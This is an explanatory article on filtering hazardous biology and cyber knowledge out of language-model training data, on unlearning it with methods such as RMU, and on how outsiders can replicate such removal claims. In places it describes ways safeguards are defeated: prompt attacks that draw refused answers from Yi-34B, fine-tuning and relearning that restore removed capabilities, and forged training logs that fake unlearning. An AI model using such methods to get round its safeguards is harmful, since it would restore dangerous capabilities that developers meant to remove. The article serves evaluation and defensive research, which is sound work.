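# Independent Replication of Data-Filtering and Unlearning Claims in AI Safety

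## How dangerous knowledge is filtered out or unlearned

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text one fragment at a time, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training text. Some of that text covers subjects that could help someone do mass harm, such as the biology of pandemic viruses or ways of breaking into computer networks. Developers have two ways to remove such knowledge. Data filtering removes documents on a chosen subject from the training data before training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. A removal claim is a statement that filtering or unlearning has taken a capability out of a model. In independent replication, other people repeat the experiment or test the model themselves to see whether the claim holds.

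### How knowledge gets into a model

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous and varied body of text, most of it from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. Facts enter the weights as a by-product of this process and are not stored as separate entries that someone could look up and delete. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe knowledge as distributed and entangled across the weights, which is a large part of why it is hard to remove afterwards.

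The next stage is shorter, uses selected data, and is called annealing or mid-training, though usage varies. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses "mid-training" for any phase between pretraining and the final tuning, typically with less data than pretraining and more than the final tuning. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, use it to cover several annealing-style phases. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data mixture usually shifts in this stage from general web text towards better material, rich in code, science and reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually falls quickly to near zero.

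Scientific papers tend to be concentrated in the annealing stage, so anyone trying to keep a scientific subject out of a model has to watch that stage closely. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on about 500 billion tokens from some 410 million web documents. They then annealed the models on 50 billion more tokens, roughly 30% of which came from academic and encyclopaedic text.

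Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and narrower dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Refusal training changes what the model outputs, but the underlying knowledge can remain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The WMDP Benchmark* with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Yi-34B, an open model from 01.AI, refused both, but an automated prompt attack drew out the answers in fewer than 50 steps.

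Two prompts are weak evidence, but other work supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with Jain and colleagues' (2023) argument that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay intact underneath. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse on two grounds, lack of knowledge and safety. When the knowledge refusals came first in training, the models learned both kinds and kept their general ability and their correct answers. In the reverse order, both dropped substantially. Refusal training can therefore damage what a model knows, but the damage is an unintended effect of how the training was run, which makes it an unreliable way to remove knowledge.

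### Filtering, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues described their filter in enough detail to follow from start to finish. It was meant to keep biology relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. They began with 24,453 papers labelled as covering such topics and 66,360 labelled as general biology. Both sets accompany WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that measures a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

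The team first built a keyword list. They had another language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on the target subject and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if papers on the target subject accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of them went into the training data without further review. This string matching cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and took almost no computation.

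A small model called a classifier can then give each remaining document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be on the target subject. The team made theirs by fine-tuning an existing text model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. They split long documents into chunks and filtered out the whole document if any chunk scored high.

Whoever filters the data must choose a threshold, the score above which a document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed roughly 5% of the annealing documents. In another version they used 0.5, which removed 2.02%. A developer who says only that it "filtered" its data could mean either of these, or something well outside that range.

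The team also varied how much of the pipeline they used. Their "strong filter" skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their "weak filter" treats pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier for annealing.

A filtered model might do worse on a biology test simply because it saw less text, or less science. For the weak filter, the team therefore refilled the annealing data with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific writing about the same. They also trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through their data, to match the 550 billion tokens used to train an otherwise identical model on the full data. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1%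 to the total compute.

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Take an invented library of 1,000 documents, 20 of which really do explain a dangerous subject:

- The keyword list flags 45 documents, 19 of the dangerous ones and 26 harmless ones. A farm newsletter lands among them because it names two animal viruses. The list misses one dangerous document, a forum post whose author used slang for everything.
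- The classifier clears 22 of the 45. It is right about 21 of these and wrong about one.
- The developer deletes the remaining 23, of which 18 are dangerous and five harmless.

The filter caught 18 of 20 dangerous documents, a recall of 90%. It deleted 23 documents in total, of which 18 were dangerous, a precision of 78%. The two dangerous documents it missed go into training. Whether they are enough to teach the subject depends on their content, which recall and precision don't measure.

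O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a recall of about 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages. They chose to err towards removing too much. In the samples they printed, even the version with the classifier removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. They assembled the test set themselves, partly with labels from Llama. They did not measure error rates on the actual training data, because labelling so many documents was too hard, so the number of dangerous documents that remained in it is unknown.

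### Unlearning by scrambling activations

Filtering doesn't help someone who already has a trained model and cannot afford to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning methods developed around privacy laws that let people ask companies to erase their data, and safety researchers later adopted them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal for safety purposes as an altered model that neither exhibits nor retains the knowledge in question and performs as it did before on unrelated tasks. In practice, researchers specify this goal with a forget set of text whose content the model should lose and a retain set of text whose content it should keep.

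Li and colleagues introduced a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses as a baseline. As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors, called activations, carry the information the model has extracted so far. RMU corrupts the activations when the text is dangerous and otherwise leaves them alone.

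To do this, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss has two parts. The first concerns the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the forget set, $L_x$ is its length in tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the copy under training. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and a random direction, which the researchers choose once and keep fixed. The number $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The formula averages the squared distance between each activation and the target point $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Reducing this average moves the activations for dangerous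 text towards a point unrelated to the text's meaning.

The second part concerns the retain set, and compares the copy with the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This part is zero as long as harmless text produces the same activations as before, and grows as they drift. The total is

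$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between forgetting and preserving. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200, so that a given squared drift on harmless text costs 1,200 times as much as the same squared distance from the target on dangerous text.

In the method's first release, the researchers steered activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Further experiments convinced them that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the activations large, which seems to leave later layers unable to process them. They then replaced the direction with a random vector and lost no performance.

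The choice of retain set affects how much harmless knowledge the model loses. Li and colleagues had a collection of general biology papers, but they used ordinary Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. As a result, the training doesn't distinguish dangerous virology from textbook virology. On the virology questions of MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Its college biology score fell much less, from 68.1% to 63.2%. RMU also adjusts only three layers of the model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

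### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues, a consortium of academics and consultants, built it at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, and the scoring software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%, the same as blind guessing.

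The questions test proxies for dangerous knowledge: its prerequisites, neighbouring topics, and individual components. A public exam on actual weapons-making would itself be a hazard because it would show every reader which facts matter. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed those that specialists flagged as sensitive.

To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive knowledge they stand in for, the team tested Zephyr-7B before and after RMU on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones both times. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one unlearning method.

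RMU brought the scores on the public questions most of the way down to chance while barely moving the general exam. Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, before and after:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

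Li and colleagues argue that a low score on the test suggests a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but that a high score does not make it dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to put the facts together. Removal claims depend mainly on the inference from low scores, which is less reliable for an unlearned model than for one never trained on the material, because an unlearned model might hold the answer and fail to output it. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained simple probes to read answers directly from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which is evidence against the simplest kind of hidden knowledge. High scores can also overstate what a model knows, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models can answer some of the questions from the options alone.

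### Why open weights raise the stakes

How much filtering and unlearning matter depends on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send it prompts, so it can monitor traffic, block suspicious requests, and patch or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't monitor or recall the downloaded copies. O'Brien and colleagues put open models only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability in 2025.

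Anyone who has the weights can also keep training them. A relearning test imitates this by training a model further on related data and measuring how much of the capability returns. In a test of their own method, RMU, Li and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set, and saw performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recover. They acknowledged this and said they had designed the method for closed models, whose owner can apply unlearning as the last step before deployment. That option is unavailable for open-weight models, so the relevant measure is tamper resistance, meaning how well a removal holds when someone modifies the weights.

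Safeguards added after training have a poor record of withstanding fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, found that a few hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo them. EleutherAI notes in its account of the project, *Deep Ignorance*, that users can also remove such safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary purpose. This weakness has led to interest in filtering, which in principle leaves no dangerous knowledge in the weights to recover. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

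Those results come from the people who built the safeguards. They wrote the keyword list or the loss function, chose the threshold and the test, and decided how hard to attack their own work. Li et al. and O'Brien et al. at least released models and code, and EleutherAI invited others to stress-test its models. Commercial developers have disclosed less. According to EleutherAI, some of them report filtering for safety, but none had described its method, said how much data it removed, or precisely measured the effect on the model's capabilities. Both the open and the closed results raise the question of who has checked them independently.

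## What a claim of removal asserts

Before anyone can check a removal claim, they have to settle what it covers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish taking the effect of training data out of a model from suppressing what the model outputs, and they warn against treating the two as interchangeable. For dangerous capabilities a finer division is useful. A developer who announces a removal might mean any of four things:

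- The behaviour claim: the model does not show the capability when someone asks for it.
- The knowledge claim: the model does not hold the knowledge in its weights.
- The recovery claim: the model cannot regain the capability within a stated budget of further training.
- The uplift claim: a person using the model gains no dangerous help from it.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it, but the claims do not form a strict hierarchy. Anyone with enough data can teach a model a subject it has never seen, so the knowledge claim can be true of a model while the recovery claim is false.

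Evaluators test the behaviour claim by questioning the model, first with a benchmark such as WMDP and then with prompts designed to get round its defences. If they find no prompt that works, that is only limited evidence for the claim. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. Evaluators can't try every input, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A behaviour claim therefore means little without an account of who tried to break it and how.

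The knowledge claim can't be tested directly, because nobody can read facts off the weights. Evaluators instead look for traces, for example by planting something in the training data and checking whether unlearning removes its effects. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) did this with corrupted examples in the training data of image classifiers and language models. Unlearning methods that had done well in other evaluations failed to remove the effects of the corrupted data, even with a fairly large computing budget.

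Relearning is the test for the recovery claim, which should include a budget stating what data the tester used, how much of it, and for how many steps. Without a budget, the claim is false of almost any model. The settings also matter. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) repeated each relearning test at several learning rates and counted the result from the rate that recovered the most.

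Testing the uplift claim requires an experiment that compares how far people get on a suitable harmless stand-in task with the model and with whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. Scores from the model alone cannot settle the claim. Bogen and colleagues observe that people can put innocuous outputs to harmful use, and that unlearning controls only the model. Conversely, a model may state an alarming fact that its user could easily have found elsewhere.

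### The never-exposed model

The usual standard for unlearning is a never-exposed model, which is trained from scratch without the data in question. If an unlearned model is indistinguishable from a never-exposed one, the data have no remaining effect on it.

Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two never-exposed models will differ from each other. Formal definitions therefore compare probabilities. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a definition that researchers borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $N$ the never-exposed one. For every set $S$ of possible models,

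$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[N \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[N \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the match is perfect. With $\delta$ at zero and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. At $\varepsilon = 50$, one procedure can make an outcome about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely as the other does, which is effectively no guarantee.

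This definition suits privacy cases, where the forget set is a list of records that someone wants removed, but there is no such list for a capability. Lee and colleagues note that in safety work the forget set is a curated collection of examples, which need not have been in the training data. Somebody has to decide which documents a never-exposed model should not have seen, and Bogen and colleagues show how arbitrary that decision can be. For example, a developer who wants a model that has never seen Spiderman can leave out the copyrighted images, but must also decide whether to leave out photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

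A data filter is a written answer to that question, which is why a filtered model can serve as the standard. Lee and colleagues define an "oracle" as a model trained on the original pretraining data with everything directly related to the capability perfectly filtered out. A team that trains a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can try unlearning on the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one.

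When an unlearned model is compared with a model trained on filtered data, the filter's two kinds of mistake bias the result in opposite directions. If the filter misses dangerous documents, the filtered-data model learns from them, which makes the unlearned model look better than it is. The unlearned model looks worse than it is when the filter removes harmless documents, because the filtered-data model then lacks background knowledge.

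Matching the standard's outputs is not enough to establish the knowledge claim. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and an oracle on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs nearly matched on both Korean and English text. When both models were trained further on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model with fresh random weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The bilingual model's faster learning must therefore have come from what its weights still held.

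### An exact comparison on small vision models

For a large language model, a never-exposed twin requires a second pretraining run, so most unlearning studies do without one. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues chose a problem small enough that they could train such twins. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, which took about three hours per model on a single graphics card. Then they tried to make the classifiers forget 500 photographs of aeroplanes, and trained never-exposed models on the other 49,500.

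A never-exposed model recognises typical aeroplanes almost perfectly because it has seen thousands of similar ones. Accuracy on typical forgotten photographs therefore does not show whether a model trained on them, so the team concentrated on atypical aeroplanes, which the never-exposed model got right slightly less than half the time.

They also turned tamper resistance into a precise condition. Suppose a tester trains both models further, on the retain set plus a few forgotten examples, and then measures accuracy on the rest of the forget set. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for that further training. An ideal unlearning method satisfies

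$$\text{Acc}\big(\mathcal{T}(U)\big) \le \text{Acc}\big(\mathcal{T}(N)\big)$$

so that further training helps the unlearned model no more than it helps one that is learning the material for the first time.

Several well-known methods failed badly. After unlearning, their accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes was near the never-exposed model's 50%. The team then trained them a little further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The never-exposed model stayed near 50% after the same further training. When the team added some forgotten photographs to the training data, the never-exposed model improved slightly, as expected from new learning.

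A common check for traces, the membership-inference test, had missed the problem. It uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in the training data, and guessing would score 50%. A simple version scored 52.2% on the never-exposed model and 51.6% on SCRUB, one of the methods after which the forgotten aeroplanes came back, so by this test the unlearning had worked perfectly.

The methods that moved the weights furthest from the original model's resisted best. One of them adds random noise to all the weights and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. The model's accuracy on forgotten photographs still rose from 45.8% to 58.6%, somewhat above the standard. Models treated with the more resistant methods also tended to classify new photographs less accurately.

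It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The classifiers had 11 to 21 million parameters, and the task was to forget particular photographs, which is a much better-defined problem than forgetting a subject. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the task for that reason. They argue that with biology, it is hard to say which knowledge is forbidden and which training examples supplied it. Researchers have seen the same kind of recovery in unlearned language models, but usually without a comparison model that had never been exposed to the material. The vision study adds a case with an exact standard, so the recovery can only be a failure to remove.

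### Reading a relearning result

An invented example shows why the comparison is needed. A developer uses unlearning to remove biology knowledge from a language model, and the model's score on a four-option test falls to 27%, close to chance. An outside team then trains the model further on a fixed set of related papers, and the score rises to 52%. The 25-point gain appears to come from hidden knowledge that has returned.

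The team then takes a never-exposed model of the same size, which also scores 27%, and gives it the same papers for the same number of steps. It reaches 35%. Those papers evidently teach a complete beginner 8 points' worth, so 8 of the unlearned model's 25 points are probably new learning too. The other 17 suggest knowledge that the unlearning left in place:

$$(52 - 27) - (35 - 27) = 17$$

In this example, the behaviour claim holds, at least for plain questions, since both models started near chance, but the knowledge claim fails. Whether the recovery claim holds depends on the score the developer promised. If the developer had promised a score below 40% after this much training, the unlearned model would exceed that limit and the never-exposed model would not. If the promised ceiling were 30%, both would exceed it, even though the never-exposed model had nothing to recover. The example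 does not test the uplift claim.

The 17-point gap between the two final scores is an estimate. Its standard error is about 2 points on a test of 1,273 questions, the size of the WMDP biology set, so the gap is much larger than chance variation would be likely to produce. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error would be about 7 points and the result much less certain. Training runs also vary, and a single never-exposed model is only one draw from the distribution in the formal definition.

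The filter used for the never-exposed model may also account for some of the gap, even if the unlearning was complete. If the filter removed a good deal of ordinary biology, that model would have less to build on and would learn the new papers more slowly. The size of the gap also depends on the training budget. It starts at zero, since the two models begin with equal scores, and it may close again if both reach the same ceiling with enough training. A curve over several budgets is therefore more informative than any single pair of scores.

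### Why weights alone cannot prove that data were unused

Some removal claims are about a model's training history. The developer says that it never trained the model on certain documents, or that it retrained the model without them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove such a claim from the weights, or even from a complete record of how the weights changed.

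1. Models learn from a batch of examples at a time, and only the average of the examples' effects reaches the weights.
2. Two different batches can have almost the same average effect.
3. A checker who recomputes a training step has to tolerate a small mismatch, because the same calculation comes out slightly differently on different hardware.
4. The developer holds the full training log. For every step that used the data in question, it can look for a substitute batch without those data that gives the same update within the tolerance, and write the substitute into the log.
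5. The altered log passes the check, and not one weight has changed. The same weights are therefore consistent with having used the data and with never having seen them.

The second step carries most of the weight, and its justification is statistical. Let $\bar g_b$ be the average update from a batch of $b$ examples drawn at random, $\mu$ the expected update, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the update from a single example. For any distance $\tau$,

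$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g_b - \mu\rVert_2 \ge \tau\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

Large batches therefore tend to produce nearly the same update. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the update from a batch of 1,000 is within 0.1 of the expected update at least 90% of the time. For two independent batches, both updates are that close at least 81% of the time, which puts them within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues call the substitution forging. They carried it out with batches of 1,000 on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the mismatch was around one part in a million.

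"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning can't be meaningfully defined by the weights it produces. Under such a definition, a developer could leave the model unchanged, forge the training log and declare the data unlearned. An auditor can check only the claim that the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. The argument also applies to filtering, since "we never trained on these documents" is a claim about how the model was trained.

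Later work has challenged the combination of steps two and three. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much recomputed training steps vary because of hardware, and found that the errors in existing forgeries are far larger, often by several orders of magnitude. A checker who sets the tolerance at the level of real hardware noise would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that under mild assumptions the data points that could stand in for a given one are extremely rare. Neither result rules out better forgeries, and Thudi and colleagues expected an arms race between forgers and checkers. But forging now looks much harder in practice than their experiment suggested.

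These replies help only a checker who has the training log. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the log's final entry, the finished weights, so the original conclusion still holds for them.

The argument still allows several kinds of checking. One is to prove that a computation took place as described. Thudi and colleagues recommend this, but caution that someone must also control where the data came from. They suggest that a regulator could bear the cost for users. The *zkUnlearner* (2025) framework uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It also includes defences against two known forging methods.

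Another approach is to audit the unlearning algorithm by running it many times. In each run of Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit, a random half of some candidate batches is trained on and then unlearned, while the other half never enters training. The auditor then tries to tell from the final model which batches were unlearned and which were never used. If the unlearning is good, the auditor should do little better than chance, and success beyond that gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. On photographs and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small bounds. Methods without one often had bounds above 50 or 60, at which a guarantee would be meaningless. The audit can refute a claim but not confirm it, because a small bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also needs repeated training runs, which makes it infeasible for large language models.

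Evaluators can also ignore the training history. The model's capabilities matter more for safety than whether a certain paper was in the training data, and anyone with the weights can test them. A 17-point gap in relearning is evidence against the knowledge claim, whatever the log contains.

### Three hard cases

Language models can use information in the prompt without any change to their weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user can therefore give a model the knowledge its developer removed. This also works on a model that was never trained on that knowledge, so even a perfect unlearning method could not prevent it.

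Giving a model the removed material in its prompt does not affect the knowledge claim, which concerns only the weights. The behaviour claim is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the evaluator may supply that material. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can pass a removal test without the material and still perform well on the topic when given it. The uplift claim depends on how much a model that can explain and apply the text helps a person who already has it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter prompts and outputs, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce.

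A model may be able to rebuild removed knowledge from the general knowledge it kept. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the tiger, the model still has everything it needs to define one, and the developer can't remove "big" and "striped" without losing the zebra. Barez and colleagues make the same objection about dangerous knowledge, arguing that a model may reconstruct particular chemical synthesis routes that were removed from harmless chemistry that it kept.

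The never-exposed standard does not answer this objection, because a never-exposed model has learned the same harmless chemistry and could do the same reasoning. An unlearned model could match it exactly and still show the capability. The standard measures the influence of certain documents, but a model may be able to reach the capability without them. Removing the foundational knowledge as well would make the model much less useful for science. The tiger example cannot show how often real models manage such a reconstruction, which is an empirical question, but the objection becomes stronger as models reason better. Testing a behaviour claim with recall questions does not address the objection. The test would also have to include problems that a model can solve only by working out the answer.

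*A model that fails at everything.* Wreck a model thoroughly enough and it will score at chance on any test of dangerous knowledge. It may even resist relearning. Che and colleagues guard against this with a score that subtracts lost general ability from the fall on the WMDP biology test, then divides by the largest fall possible. A score of 1 means that the model drops to chance on the dangerous subject and loses nothing else. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Three of them show the range:

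| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU (multiple choice) | MT-Bench (long answers) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The three methods are nearly tied on the biology test but differ on long answers, because the models made with Gradient Difference and TAR often struggled to write fluently. A multiple-choice exam misses much of this damage. Gradient Difference lost 12 points on MMLU, while its long-answer score fell by five sixths. TAR was designed to resist tampering and held up best when Che and colleagues tampered with the models, so it would have looked like the best method on that measure alone. A recovery claim therefore needs an accompanying measure of general ability, preferably one that requires the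 model to write.

Comparison with a never-exposed model would reveal the damage, since that model lacks only the chosen subject. A model that does worse than the never-exposed model on the forget set has also failed to match it. In the vision study, one method trained the classifier to give random labels to the forgotten photographs. The membership test then identified those photographs with 94.8% accuracy, because the classifier's outputs for them were so unusual.

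## What makes a replication independent

A developer's removal claim can be wrong even when it is stated precisely, with a budget and a comparison model that was never trained on the removed material. The code may have a bug, the result may come from a lucky training run, the test may be weak, or the method may work only in the setting the developer tested. Which of these errors outsiders can find depends on how much of the original work they redo.

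### Four kinds of check

The easiest check is to rerun the original code on the original data and see whether the results match the published numbers. Outsiders can also download a released model and run their own tests on it. In a direct replication, other people repeat the experiment as closely as possible with new runs, which for a filtering study means pretraining new models from scratch. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method, model or measure.

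Authors don't agree on what to call the different types of replication. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call direct replication "replicability" and conceptual replication "reproducibility", and they acknowledge that the definitions are contested. Both definitions require a different team with independently developed materials, so rerunning someone's code would count as neither.

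| Check | Bug | Lucky training run | Weak test | Result confined to one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Testing the released model | Only in the evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| Direct replication from scratch | Only with rewritten code | Yes | No | No |
| Conceptual replication | Often, with new code | Sometimes | Only with a new test | Yes |

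Rerunning the original code catches missing files, undocumented settings and miscopied numbers. It seldom catches bugs, because the same code repeats the same mistakes. Rewriting the code from the published description takes far longer, but mistakes tend to surface because the second programmer has to think through every step.

Testing a released model is the natural way to find a weak test, since outsiders can ask other questions or fine-tune for longer than the original study did. But they are examining the same weights, so any effect of chance in the original training remains. Retest scores can also vary by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine released models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points,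 and scores varied most on the smallest tests. This problem affects tests that ask a model to write an answer, but not WMDP's usual scoring, which involves no random draw.

Of the four, only direct replication is designed to show whether the same procedure gives the same result twice. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution, so a team repeating the study would have to rerun their published filter. If it also used the original benchmark, the team would learn nothing about whether the benchmark was any good.

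Conceptual replications are hard to interpret when they fail. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies such as toxicity. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their data, filters and model sizes, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which difference mattered.

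### Independent in what respect

A replication can be independent in some respects but not others, including its people, code, data, filter, benchmark and funding. Two filtering studies from August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, illustrate this. For the second, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at Anthropic. O'Brien, in the forum notes *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, welcomed their work because a second team had reached results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

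The two papers share no authors, and they use different data and filters. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on DCLM, a public collection of web pages, while Anthropic used its own data. Anthropic's filter was a small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text, with no keyword list. In these respects, the second study is a real test of the first.

The two studies are not independent in their benchmark, because both measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues used the papers that accompany WMDP to build their filter and to supply the text for their relearning tests, and they based a second set of 1,000 questions on the abstracts. Those papers include the ones that WMDP's biology questions were written from, so the filter was built to recognise the sources of those questions. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues had a model answer WMDP questions to produce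 the harmful documents on which they compared their classifiers.

Suppose a filter removes everything WMDP covers but leaves in a dangerous subject that WMDP omits. Both teams would report success, and so would a third team using WMDP. A replication that uses the full benchmark also inherits its known flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 without seeing the question. They excluded those 405 from one of their main measures.

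*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often choose datasets and tools because they are convenient, and that the field's usual idea of rigour doesn't include showing that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers need a shared benchmark to compare the two filters, but a replication of a removal claim should also include at least one test whose questions come from people and sources that had no part in building the filter.

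Overlap between people is easier to miss. Stephen Casper led the relearning tests and the comparisons with unlearning in *Deep Ignorance*. The team chose its main unlearning method for comparison based on tests in a paper by Che and colleagues, which Casper also co-wrote. This overlap is not improper, and it is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the two papers are not separate opinions on how to attack a model.

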